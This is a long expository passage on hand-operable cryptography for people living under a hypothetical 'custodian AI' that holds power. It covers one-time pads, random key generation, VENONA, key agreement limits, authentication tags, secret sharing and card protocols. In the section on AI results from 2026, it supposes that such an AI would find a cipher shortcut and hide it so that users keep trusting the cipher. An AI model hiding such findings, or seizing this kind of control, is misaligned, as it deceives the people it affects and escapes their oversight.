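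Lasry used hill climbing, in which a program starts with a random key, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the decrypted text looks more like language. This works on any cipher where a nearly correct key gives nearly correct text, which is true of many hand ciphers because they are so simple. But the hardest of the Handycipher challenges had more than 7,000 characters, and Lasry thought a 500-letter message was probably quite safe.

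In *SPIRALE*, Allard (2019) aimed for the strength of a 128-bit key with a 28-letter key divided into four seven-letter words. The sender looks up letters in a scrambled table to expand two of the words into 49 letters of keystream, then generates more the same way if the message is longer. Shannon's bound still applies because the whole keystream is derived from 28 letters, although Allard called the system a one-time-pad cipher.

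Allard also suggested taking the key from the first and last lines of a page in a book that both people own. Such a key is much easier to guess than its length suggests. If the world has a hundred million books of 300 pages each, an enemy who knows the rule has only 30 billion keys to try, or about 35 bits, and an AI with a digital library could try them all.

Using a long passage from a book as the whole keystream has the same problem. If each of those hundred million books offers a million places to start, the choice of passage provides about 47 bits of key, and 15 letters of ciphertext are enough to identify it. Hellman and Diffie noted in 1979 that adding four unrelated English texts together as key would defeat every attack, but their calculation treats the texts as unknown to the attacker. Four passages from published books provide at most about 186 bits in total, however long they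 are.

### What AI did to computational security in 2026

People trust ciphers like Solitaire and LC4 because good codebreakers have looked for a shortcut and not found one. In 2026, AI systems repeatedly found things that good codebreakers and mathematicians had missed.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review. In July Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving 128 bits of strength, for example, would reduce the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

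In September, PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896 had been factored with Claude, 16 days after RSA-260 was factored. Both numbers come from an old public contest. The result set a record, but it did not expose anyone's messages, because RSA-896 has 270 digits and RSA keys in ordinary use have more than 600.

On 26 October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n in the worst case. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude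 model had found without human input.

The new algorithms may not help an attacker break a cipher with a short key. Anyone can rewrite the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem, but the n switches have to represent the key and every intermediate step of the encryption, which for a page of LC4 would mean many thousands of them. The new algorithms make the exponent grow more slowly than n, but it could still be larger than the exponent of 138 that an attacker faces by trying keys. The refutation removed a reason for thinking that certain problems must be hard, but it did not provide a fast way to solve them, and P versus NP is still open.

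The results of 30 November concern lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several systems meant to resist quantum computers, including the US standards institute NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of certain problems about these grids. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows far more slowly than exponentially. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. The best older attacks remain much better, though they are also far from practical.

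The algorithm gains its advantage as each component of the lattice grows, but the NIST standards keep that size fixed and add security by using more components. CIRG expected improvements to the attack in the near future and could not say whether they would ever threaten the standards in practice. Otto (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two standards. According to Chowdhary (2026) in *Anthropic's lattice findings*, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others still joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant systems, because existing systems such as RSA are easier for a quantum computer to break.

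AI mathematics has also increased confidence in some cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regularities the new attack exploits, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for their security. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had tried to prove since the 1970s. The result puts a lower limit on the number of additions and multiplications needed for a particular calculation with matrices. A similar lower limit for breaking a cipher would be valuable, but nobody has one. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that LC4 is safe, because it would concern the hardest cases of problems whose size can grow without limit, and LC4 has a fixed number of tiles.

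None of these results applies directly to hand ciphers, which use neither factoring nor lattices. But Solitaire has the same basic design as many computer ciphers, with a secret state that changes at every step and an output that reveals a little of that state each time. AI developers can already measure how well models break computer ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), for example, tests language models on designs that include small ciphers submitted to a NIST competition. A system that did well on those would probably be good at breaking Solitaire too.

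HAWK is the most worrying precedent. It had far more expert attention than LC4 is likely to have had, and the attack took a model less than three days. People learned about that attack at once and stopped relying on HAWK. But a custodian AI that found a shortcut for breaking LC4 would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the cipher's users would go on trusting it.

### What adversary A can read

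Adversary A has unlimited computing power, so shortcuts make no difference to it. It can read any message longer than the unicity distance, which for these ciphers is roughly the following.

| Cipher | Key in bits | Unicity distance in letters |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | 38 | 12 |
| Simple substitution | 88 | 28 |
| Solitaire with an 80-character passphrase | 112 | 35 |
| LC4 | 138 | 43 |
| Solitaire with a random deck | 237 | 74 |
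| One-time pad | 4.7 for every letter of the message | none |

These averages assume that A knows the method and the message is in ordinary English. If the message is shorter than the distance, A is left with several possible readings, which it can rank using what it already knows about the writers. A freshly shuffled deck might hide a single message of a dozen letters from A almost as well as a pad would, but nobody has proved that for Solitaire. The friends would also need a new deck order for the next message.

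A real custodian AI would have large but limited computing power. It could read VIC messages easily. Trying all the keys of LC4 at a billion billion a second would take about ten million billion years, so it would need a shortcut or a quantum computer. The best general method of quantum search would cut the number of tries to about its square root, or 2⁶⁹ for LC4, which an AI with a planet's industry might manage. A random Solitaire deck would still require more than 2¹¹⁸ tries, so a shortcut seems a more likely danger than quantum search.

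The AI can also store every ciphertext it intercepts and go back to it when it finds a better method. That would not matter for a message about a meeting at dawn tomorrow, which has to stay secret only overnight, but it would matter for a list of the people in a resistance group, which has to stay secret for as long as they live.

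## Making, sharing and destroying keys

The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that two people already hold identical lists of random letters. Somebody has to produce those letters, copy them, get one copy to another town and burn the pages afterwards. Even governments with trained staff have made mistakes in several of these steps.

### Random letters by hand

The two friends drew their letters from a hat, which works well. Kennesaw State University's *The One-Time Pad, an unbreakable Vigenère cipher* (2018), a take-home exercise, has students draw from 26 Scrabble tiles, one for each letter, and warns against using the whole set. A full English set has twelve Es and one Q, so the key would contain too many Es.

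Dice can also generate characters. *Throwing dice for "random" numbers* (Thornburg, 2018) quotes Arnold Reinhold's suggestion for turning rolls of two dice into characters with a six-by-six table. If a red die chooses the row and a blue die chooses the column, a table for letters alone could look like this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| 2 | G | H | I | J | K | L |
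| 3 | M | N | O | P | Q | R |
| 4 | S | T | U | V | W | X |
| 5 | Y | Z | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A red 3 and a blue 4 give P. If the throw gives one of the ten empty squares, the friends throw both dice again. Each square has the same 1-in-36 chance, so all 26 letters are equally likely. A letter takes about 1.4 throws on average. A year of daily four-letter messages needs 1,460 letters, which take about 2,000 throws, or less than six hours at ten seconds a throw.

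Coins and dice may be slightly uneven. The mathematician John von Neumann corrected for a coin's bias by tossing it twice and recording heads for heads-tails, tails for tails-heads, and nothing if both tosses matched, in which case he started again. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads-tails and tails-heads each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the recorded results are unbiased. The method works only if the bias stays constant and one toss doesn't affect the next. It is also slow, since with this coin each recorded result takes about four tosses and each letter of a key takes about 26.

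### How much a bias gives away

Throwing again is tedious, but if the friends avoid it by filling the ten empty squares with a second set of the letters A to J, those letters will turn up twice as often as the others.

Suppose they do this, and A gives DAWN, NOON and DUSK a one-third chance each before it intercepts AQGE. DAWN requires the key XQKR and DUSK requires XWOU, and every letter in those keys has a 1-in-36 chance. NOON requires NCSR, in which C has a 2-in-36 chance and the other letters have a 1-in-36 chance. The friends are therefore twice as likely to send AQGE if the message is NOON as they are if it is DAWN or DUSK, and Bayes' rule changes A's probabilities to 25% for DAWN, 50% for NOON and 25% for DUSK.

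However, A can learn at most about 0.09 bits per letter from this leak. That is the difference between the 4.70 bits a ciphertext letter can carry at most and the 4.61 bits a key letter from the overfilled table carries. Over 1,460 letters it comes to at most 126 bits, while that much ordinary English contains about 2,200. The British codebreaker John Tiltman wrote in *Some Principles of Cryptographic Security* that pads need only be unpredictable, not absolutely random, and that codebreakers had often wasted a great deal of time on slight biases. A superintelligence would exploit a bias more efficiently, but the same limit would apply.

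### Letters that people make up

People who invent "random" letters produce a much larger bias. For *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues asked 20 students to call out digits from 1 to 9 in random order, one a second, in two series of 300. A simple program learned each student's favourite patterns from one series and used them to guess the other. It got 27% of the digits right on average and up to 46% for the most predictable student, compared with 11% for blind guessing. The patterns also differed enough between students that the program, given two series by one student and one by somebody else, picked out the odd one in up to 88% of cases, against 50% by chance. Made-up key might therefore give A a clue to who wrote it as well as to the message it hides.

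The students had only a second per digit, and someone writing a pad more slowly might do better. People have been harder to predict in other experiments. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites earlier research in which the best predictions of made-up coin flips had a mean squared error just above 0.24. The error for a fair coin is 0.25, and a forecaster who can call 60% of flips correctly scores 0.24. Soviet typists apparently made up some pads at the keyboard, and codebreakers could do little with them unless the Soviets made some other mistake.

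Still, some habits are strong and nearly universal. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* notes that people strongly avoid giving the same digit twice in a row, although about a tenth of truly random digits repeat the one before. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* found that a model matched human sequences more closely when it accounted for how long ago the person had last used each number.

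Suppose one friend makes up the key and never writes the same letter twice in a row. That friend answers one question on Monday and another on Tuesday, each time enciphering a single letter, Y or N, with the next letter of the key. Both ciphertexts are Q. If the pad were properly random, A would learn nothing. But because this key never repeats a letter, the two key letters differ, so the two answers must differ as well, and A knows that the friend said yes once and no once.

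### Pads from a machine

A key can also look random and still be predictable. From the 1920s the German Foreign Office printed pads for its most secret telegrams on a machine with a separate wheel for each digit on the sheet. After clerks printed two copies of a sheet, the wheels moved on one place for the next sheet, except for some that a system of stops held still. The clerks then shuffled the sheets and bound them in hundreds. Tiltman writes in *The GEE System-I* that the ministry relied on the system for over ten years, and that captured pads carried as many as eight signatures certifying that staff had followed the security measures.

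In July 1940, after the arrest of a suspected German agent, American codebreakers obtained 3,600 of these sheets. According to a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), a study of the photographed pages found the digits "essentially random". Later in the war, the codebreakers returned to the sheets and found the connection between one sheet and the next. By late 1944 they had put the sheets back into printing order and begun to read current messages. Many telegrams began with the word *geheim* ("secret"). Correctly guessing such a word gave the codebreakers several digits of key, which helped them reconstruct the rest.

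Someone who captures half of a pad that the friends made with dice learns nothing about the other half. Dice and draws from a hat don't rely on a machine whose wheels an attacker could reconstruct.

### Using the same key twice

Suppose the friends have good random key but carelessly encipher a second message with the same four letters. XQKR turned DAWN into AQGE, and it turns HELP into EUVG. A subtracts one ciphertext from the other.

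| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUVG | 4 | 20 | 21 | 6 |
| AQGE | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| EUVG − AQGE | 4 | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| HELP − DAWN | 4 | 4 | 15 | 2 |

The last two rows match because the key is in both ciphertexts and cancels out:

(M₂ + K) − (M₁ + K) = M₂ − M₁.

A can now test guesses at the first message by adding the differences to get the second. NOON gives RSDP and DUSK gives HYHM, but DAWN gives HELP, which makes sense. Friedman found that a truly random key prevents this check, but using the key twice makes it possible again.

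With only four letters, other pairs of words might fit by coincidence, but with longer messages, normally only one sensible pair of texts will fit. At 1.5 bits of information a letter, two English texts contain 3 bits of uncertainty per letter between them, and the difference between the ciphertexts can supply up to 4.7 bits. A doesn't need to know that the friends have reused a page, because it can subtract every message it has stored from every other.

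### VENONA

The best-known failure of this kind exposed Soviet spies in the United States. A pad should exist in exactly two copies, but for a few months in early 1942 the Soviet secret service, later known as the KGB, printed extra copies of more than 35,000 pages. Each page held 60 groups of five digits, so the duplicates came to over ten million digits of key. The NSA cryptologist Cecil Phillips gives these figures in an account printed in Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996). Phillips could not say why the pages were duplicated, but noted that the Soviet regime was under great strain. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA* attributes the duplication to the German advance toward Moscow.

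The printers bound the duplicate pages into different pads, often with different page numbers, and the pads went to users who were far apart. The clerks who used the pages could not have known that anyone else had copies.

American codebreakers at Arlington Hall, an army site in Virginia, began work on the stored telegrams in February 1943. That autumn Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of duplicate key in trade messages. The next breakthrough came in November 1944, when, according to the Almanac, Genevieve Feinstein realised that Soviet clerks were sending a group of key from the pad unenciphered in each message. If two messages showed the same group in the right position, their senders had used the same page. The KGB had changed how its clerks marked a message's starting point only that May, possibly after a warning that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet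 code. Benson and Warner write that the change made the codebreakers' work easier.

After matching the pages and removing the key, the codebreakers still had only code numbers, because Soviet clerks had replaced words and phrases with four-digit numbers from a codebook before adding the key. The linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed one codebook without ever seeing a copy. In December 1946 Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project.

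The work lasted until 1980 and produced translations of about 3,000 messages, many of them partial. Hatch (2022) estimates in *VENONA* that the codebreakers exploited about 2,000 of roughly 8,000 KGB messages and 500 of roughly 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence. NSA's *Venona Story* gives the share of messages from two KGB offices to Moscow that the codebreakers could read.

| Office and year | Share readable |
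|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 15% |
| New York, 1944 | 49% |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |

Few of the 1942 messages used duplicate pages, and the codebook for 1942 and 1943 was harder to reconstruct. Hatch notes that the codebreakers could not always read messages even when two of them shared a page. They recovered nothing in 37 years of work from messages whose pages the Soviets had used only once.

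The KGB learned about the project from its agents William Weisband and Kim Philby, but it could not take back telegrams the Americans had already stored. A custodian AI would presumably store everything too, and would need much less time to analyze it. One computer could now quickly compare all of the roughly 112 million pairs in Hatch's 15,000 messages. Friends who enciphered plain English would also lack the codebook that protected Soviet messages for so long.

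### How many pads a group needs

Two friends need two copies of one pad. If 100 people all want to write to each other privately, every pair needs its own pad, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pads. Each person has to hide 99 of them. If every pad held 1,460 letters, each person's share of the dice throwing would take about 280 hours a year.

The group could instead choose one trusted person as a hub and make 99 pads, one for each of the others. A member who wants to write to another enciphers the message for the hub, who deciphers it and enciphers it again for the recipient. This uses twice as much key per message, and the hub reads every message. If the hub were an informer, or if someone searched the hub's house, all 100 people would be exposed.

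Giving everyone a copy of the same pad is no better, because two members might unknowingly use the same page, and anyone who finds one copy can read the whole group's messages.

Tiltman thought pads impractical for many people who often need to write to each other, but good for agents who each report to one office. In 1941 he had to replace the British fleet's general cipher, which had 1,700 holders. Giving each pair of holders a private pad would have required 1,444,150 pads. He instead had all the ships share a printed sheet of digits each day and read their key through the windows of a plastic grille that fitted over the sheet in 100 positions. A resistance group could make a similar compromise, but it would lose perfect secrecy.

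### Why strangers cannot agree on a key in the open

The friends could avoid carrying all this paper if they could agree on a key by letter. Computers do something similar every day, using a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. It works on paper with small numbers.

Suppose Ruth and Omar have never met. They openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Ruth secretly picks 6, multiplies six 5s together, divides by 23 and sends Omar the remainder, which is 8. Omar secretly picks 15, does the same calculation with fifteen 5s and sends back 19. Ruth then multiplies six 19s together, and Omar multiplies fifteen 8s together. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, which is their key.

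Adversary A has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19. It tries the powers of 5 in turn, finds that the sixth gives 8, and calculates the key as Ruth did. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits to make this search too long, but an adversary with unlimited computing power can still complete it.

Even a cleverer exchange of letters would not give Ruth and Omar a key that A can't work out. Say they throw dice in private and write to each other for as long as they like, while A reads every letter but changes nothing. Ruth then works out a key from the letters and her own throws, and Omar does the same with his. A can list every set of throws that Ruth could have made, given the letters she sent. If two sets on the list led her to different keys, Omar couldn't tell which one she threw, because he has seen only the letters and they fit both. In one of the two cases, his key wouldn't match hers. So if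 their keys are always to match, every set on the list must lead to the same key, and A can use any of them to work it out.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* (Maurer, 1997) proved that tolerating a few failures doesn't help either. In any exchange between strangers to agree on a k-bit key, at least one of three quantities exceeds 1 − 3/(k + 2): the probability that the two keys differ, the number of bits the eavesdropper learns about the key, or the number of bits by which the key falls short of full randomness. For a 100-bit key, that bound is about 0.97.

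### Exceptions

This result assumes that Ruth and Omar start with no related information and that everyone reads the messages without error. Maurer's *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information* (1993) had already studied the case where the two start with related observations and the enemy has observations of its own. TU Berlin's *Secret Key Generation from Common Randomness* notes that Rudolf Ahlswede and Imre Csiszár independently formulated the same problem that year.

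Suppose a satellite broadcasts random bits so faintly that Ruth, Omar and A each mishear 20% of them, independently. Omar's bits then differ from Ruth's 32% of the time, and so do A's. Ruth takes four of the bits she heard and secretly chooses 0 or 1. She flips all four if she chose 1, leaves them unchanged if she chose 0, and announces the result. Omar compares it with his own four bits. If all four match or all four differ, he tells her to keep that block. Otherwise they drop it. In the blocks they keep, Omar is wrong about Ruth's choice less than 5% of the time. A is wrong about 16% of the time, because it can't choose which blocks they keep. Further steps can correct the remaining errors and combine partly known bits into a shorter key that A hardly knows.

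Maurer showed that this method can't produce a perfectly secret key with more than I(X;Y | Z) bits, where X, Y and Z are what Ruth, Omar and the enemy observed, and I(X;Y | Z) is the number of bits X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. If A has an aerial good enough to hear the satellite without error, the limit is zero, because Ruth's mistakes reveal nothing about Omar's. A custodian AI could build very good aerials, or own the satellite.

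Two people can also make a shared key if the enemy's storage is limited. If a source broadcasts more random letters than the enemy can record, Ruth and Omar can each copy letters from randomly chosen positions, compare the positions later, and use the letters they both copied. But if they each copy 1,000 letters from a broadcast of a million, they can expect to have only one in common, and a million letters fit on any cheap memory card. If the broadcast were too big for a superintelligence to store, people copying by hand would have practically no letters in common.

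Quantum key distribution uses extremely faint pulses of light. An eavesdropper who measures the pulses disturbs them, which the two users can detect. The method needs lasers, detectors and usually an optical fibre, so it can't be done by hand. People under a custodian AI might have to get this equipment from the AI.

These methods also need a way to stop the AI from sending messages in Ruth's name. Maurer points out that a short key shared in advance can do this, and that the methods then turn a short secret into a long one. Ruth and Omar would still have to meet first, or trust someone to carry the short key between them.

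### Burning the pages

Used pages of a pad are dangerous to keep. If A has stored every ciphertext and then seizes the key the friends used, it can read all those messages in minutes. If both friends have burned each page after use, A gets only the unused pages, and the old messages stay secret even if the friends are willing to help A, unless they remember what they wrote. Both friends have to destroy their copies, because A can decrypt the messages with either one.

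A secret photograph of the pad is more damaging than a theft, because the friends have no reason to stop using the remaining pages and A can read each new message as it arrives.

The German Foreign Office perforated some of its pads so that clerks could tear out and destroy each page after using it. The instructions on one pad told clerks at the receiving end to keep any page that seemed unused for as long as the slowest post could take, because a message enciphered with it might still be on its way. The two friends would likewise have to keep a page if the courier carrying its message were late.

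An enemy can still use half-burned paper years later. On 22 June 1941, KGB officers in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo, Finland, managed to burn only part of a codebook before troops overran the building. The Germans obtained it, and in 1945 an American team found a photocopy in a castle in Saxony. According to NSA's history, codebreakers recognised its connection with the VENONA messages only in 1953. They then used it to help read telegrams from 1942 and 1943. The friends would have to burn their pages completely, along with every sheet of working and any sheet underneath that took an impression of the pencil.

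Correspondents also have to replace the key they burn. They can't do this by enciphering new key with the old, because each thousand letters of new key would use up a thousand letters of old key. New key has to reach them some other way. For the African National Congress's Operation Vula in South Africa, a flight attendant carried it on disks.

Secret writing by hand therefore starts with a meeting or a delivery that nobody observes, and a camera in the room would spoil it. But a notebook of 20,000 random letters lasts more than thirteen years at four letters an evening. Some people might have exchanged notebooks before the AI took power, when nobody was watching them. They would not need to meet again for years, and the AI would have to find the notebooks.

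## Authentication, shared secrets and joint decisions by hand

The courier who carries the friends' messages might work for the AI. Encrypting with a notebook of random letters keeps the messages perfectly secret, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing them on the way.

Suppose A is 95% sure, as before, that AQGE means DAWN, and wants the friend who receives it to turn up at dusk instead. A works out how far to shift each letter of DAWN to get DUSK, then shifts the letters of AQGE by the same amounts.

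| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK − DAWN | 0 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| AQGE | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum, less 26 where needed | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| New ciphertext | A | K | C | B |

The friend subtracts XQKR from AKCB, gets DUSK and misses the meeting. If A had guessed wrong and the message had been NOON, the same change would have produced NIKK, and the friend would have suspected something. But friends who save key by using a single letter for each message don't get that warning, because every letter they could receive means something.

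### A tag that a forger has to guess

The friends need authentication, which is proof that a message comes from someone who holds the key and that nobody has altered it. They can authenticate messages with a little extra random key and some school arithmetic.

They number the messages they might send from 0 to 100. For each message they also need two secret random numbers from the same range, a and b. The sender multiplies the message number m by a, adds b, divides by the prime number p = 101 and keeps the remainder, which is the tag:

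t = a·m + b mod p.

If a is 17, b is 58 and the message is number 23, then 17 × 23 + 58 = 449, which leaves a remainder of 45. The sender enciphers the 23 with the pad and sends the enciphered number with the tag 45. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the tag.

Suppose A knows that the message is 23 and wants to replace it with 24. For every possible a, exactly one b gives the tag 45, so A faces 101 equally likely pairs. The tag for message 24 is 45 + a, and since a could be anything from 0 to 100, so could the tag. The same is true of any other false message, because 101 is prime and each value of a gives a different tag. However much computing power A has, it can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

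One chance in 101 may be too many when lives depend on the message. A second tag with its own a and b reduces it to one in 10,201, and a third to about one in a million. A wrong guess also shows the friends that someone is interfering.

For longer messages, the sender multiplies successive parts of the message by a, a², a³ and so on. With the same key, the tag for DAWN is

3a + 0a² + 22a³ + 13a⁴ + b = 47 mod 101.

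A forger who replaces DAWN with another four-letter word now has up to 4 chances in 101 of success, because an equation of the fourth degree can have four solutions. Bernstein's *Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (2003) uses this method with 128-bit numbers and messages of up to a million parts. A forger who made a billion attempts a second for a million years would have less than one chance in eight billion of getting any of them accepted.

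Bernstein's proof also shows that the friends can keep the same a for every message if they use a new b each time. Each tag then uses about as much key as a letter and a half of text. If they repeat b as well, the tags reveal the key. For example, message 30 has the tag 63 under the old key. Subtracting the first tag from this one gives 7a = 18 mod 101, so a must be 17.

The idea came from a gambling problem described in *Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974). A casino owner has a manager who under-reports the slot machines' takings and keeps the difference. The owner wants each machine to punch its takings onto a paper tape in a form that the manager can't fake, even though the manager knows the true figure and handles the tape. The paper's solution needed a long key for a long message. *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*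 (Wegman and Carter, 1981) showed that a short key was enough.

Limiting a forger's chance of success requires a long enough key. *On the cardinality of systematic authentication codes via error-correcting codes* (1996) credits Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane with the bound that a forger facing K possible keys always has a strategy that works with probability at least 1/√K. The friends' tag has 101 × 101 possible keys and a forgery rate of 1 in 101, so no scheme with that many keys could do better.

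A tag can show the receiver who wrote a message, but it can't prove this to anyone else because, as Bernstein points out, the receiver shares the key and could have produced the tag too. That would help a writer whose correspondent handed everything to the authorities, if the authorities cared about proof. A tag also can't stop the AI from burning the letter.

### Splitting a secret between several people

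Suppose three people have hidden the group's spare notebooks in one of eleven places, numbered 0 to 10. If all three know the place, an informer or a frightened member can give it away. If only one knows and that person dies, the group loses the notebooks.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to divide a secret so that any two of the three can recover it, but one alone learns nothing. Say the notebooks are at place 7. The person making the shares chooses a random number from 0 to 10, here 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11.

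| Member | x | 7 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| Omar | 2 | 13 | (2, 2) |
| Lena | 3 | 16 | (3, 5) |

Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's height at x = 0. Ruth and Omar can find it by doubling her number and subtracting his, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, and 18 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. For Lena and Ruth, the slope between their points is (5 − 10)/2. Since −5 and 6 have the same remainder, the slope is 6/2 = 3, and going back one step from Ruth's 10 also gives 7.

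From his own share, Omar knows only that the line passes through (2, 2). Each of the eleven hiding places has a line through that point, with a slope of 1 from place 0, 10 from place 4 and 3 from place 7. Since every slope was equally likely, every place is still equally likely. If the AI captures Omar and his share, it learns nothing new about where the notebooks are. To require three people instead of two, the group uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

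Members can lie about their shares. If Lena says 6 instead of 5, she and Ruth calculate that the notebooks are at place 1, and Ruth can't tell that this is wrong. If there is a fourth share, (4, 8), and all four people are present, the three correct shares lie on one line and Lena's doesn't, so the group can find both the secret and the liar.

People already split secrets by hand to protect Bitcoin. *codex32* (Curr, Sneed and Poelstra, 2023) proposes a standard for splitting a Bitcoin wallet's master secret into as many as 31 shares, with between two and nine needed to recover it. The standard uses an alphabet of 32 characters, and users do all the arithmetic with lookup tables, which they can cut out and assemble as rotating paper wheels. A 128-bit secret becomes a string of 48 characters, 13 of which are a checksum that can correct up to four wrong characters. The checksum is meant for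 accidental errors and doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

The work is slow. Poelstra's *Codex32* estimates 30 to 60 minutes to make a checksum, which users should do twice to catch mistakes, and another 5 to 10 minutes for each share used to derive a new one. *Announcing Penlock v1* describes a similar paper calculator whose makers dropped Shamir's scheme for a simpler method that makes only three shares, any two of which recover the secret.

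Poelstra's reason for accepting this is that nobody can really check what a computer does with a secret, whereas a secret on paper appears only where the user wrote it. The argument would be much stronger for people whose computers all belonged to a custodian AI.

### Finding out whether two people are willing

People organising in secret face a risk before they have any secrets to share, because whoever first says "I would join" has confessed to someone who may not feel the same way.

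den Boer (1990), in *More Efficient Match-Making and Satisfiability*, solved the romantic version of this problem with five playing cards: three identical spades and two identical hearts. Ruth and Omar each take one heart and one spade, and they place the third spade face down between them. Ruth puts her two cards face down on its left and Omar puts his on its right. Each puts the heart on the outside to say yes, or next to the middle card to say no.

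| Ruth | Omar | The row, if anyone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | ♥ ♠ ♠ ♠ ♥ |
| Yes | No | ♥ ♠ ♠ ♥ ♠ |
| No | Yes | ♠ ♥ ♠ ♠ ♥ |
| No | No | ♠ ♥ ♠ ♥ ♠ |

They gather the cards into a pile without changing the order and take turns cutting it by moving some cards from the top to the bottom. Then they lay the cards face up in a circle. If both said yes, the hearts are next to each other. The other three rows all form the same circle, with the hearts apart, so after the cuts nobody can tell which of the three rows it was.

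If Ruth says yes and Omar says no, Ruth learns that Omar refused, but Omar can't tell whether she volunteered. If both refuse, neither learns anything about the other.

The trick depends on random cuts. Omar knows how many cards he moved himself, so only Ruth's cut hides her answer from him. People asked to cut a pile nearly always move something, although leaving it alone should be as likely as any other cut. Kim and Cetinkaya (2025), in *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles*, calculated how much this habit reveals. Suppose Omar says no, Ruth never leaves the pile alone, and the row comes out as ♠ ♥ ♠ ♥ ♠. It can't have started that way, so she must have said yes. By their formula, this habit exposes the cutter's answer one time in four. After three such cuts, Omar's best guess in the revealing cases would be right only 52% of the time. Ruth could also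 roll a die out of his sight to choose how many cards to move.

The trick protects a volunteer only from people who answer truthfully, and cutting the cards can't stop Omar from lying. In *The Match-making Problem*, van de Graaf writes that he never understood how such a protocol could help with real matchmaking, since a person can say yes just to check and then back out. An informer could say yes to everyone and collect the names of those who also said yes.

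The cards do something that conversation can't. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) notes that two people with unlimited computing power can't work out even a simple joint answer of this kind by exchanging messages without one of them leaking extra information. Any conversation that could happen when both say no must be just as likely when only Ruth says yes, because Omar mustn't learn her answer. It must also be just as likely when only Omar says yes, because Ruth mustn't learn his. Each person's words depend only on their own answer, their own dice and what they have heard so far, so the conversation must be just as likely when both say yes. It therefore can't show them whether both are willing or neither is.

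Later designs need fewer cards or serve more people. Mizuki, Kumamoto and Sone, in *The Five-Card Trick Can Be Done with Four Cards*, removed one card and proved that four is the minimum. *Balance-Based Cryptography* (2025) cites a proof that 2n + 6 cards are enough for any yes-or-no question about the answers of n people, and 2n + 2 if it doesn't matter who gave which answer. Ten people could therefore use 22 cards to learn only whether at least six of them are willing. *A Complexity Hierarchy of Shuffles in Card-Based Protocols* (2026) reports that most of these designs use only a few practical kinds of shuffle, because others are harder to carry out. Inventors have also built such protocols from envelopes, combination locks and PEZ sweet dispensers.

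### Hiding who sent a message

A group may also want to let a member speak without the others knowing who spoke. In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988), three cryptographers learn that somebody has already paid for their dinner. They want to know whether it was one of them or the NSA, without exposing a colleague who paid.

Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that anyone who paid says the opposite. Each coin counts in two people's answers, so the number of "different" answers is even if everyone is truthful and odd if one person gives a false answer.

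Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena do this, and Omar paid. Ruth and Omar's coin shows heads, Omar and Lena's shows tails, and Lena and Ruth's shows heads.

| | Coins seen | Truth | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Heads, heads | Same | Same |
| Omar | Heads, tails | Different | Same |
| Lena | Tails, heads | Different | Different |

With one "different" answer, everyone knows that one of the three paid. Ruth can't see the coin between the other two. If it shows tails, Omar gave the false answer, and if it shows heads, Lena did. The coin is fair, so Ruth has no reason to suspect one more than the other.

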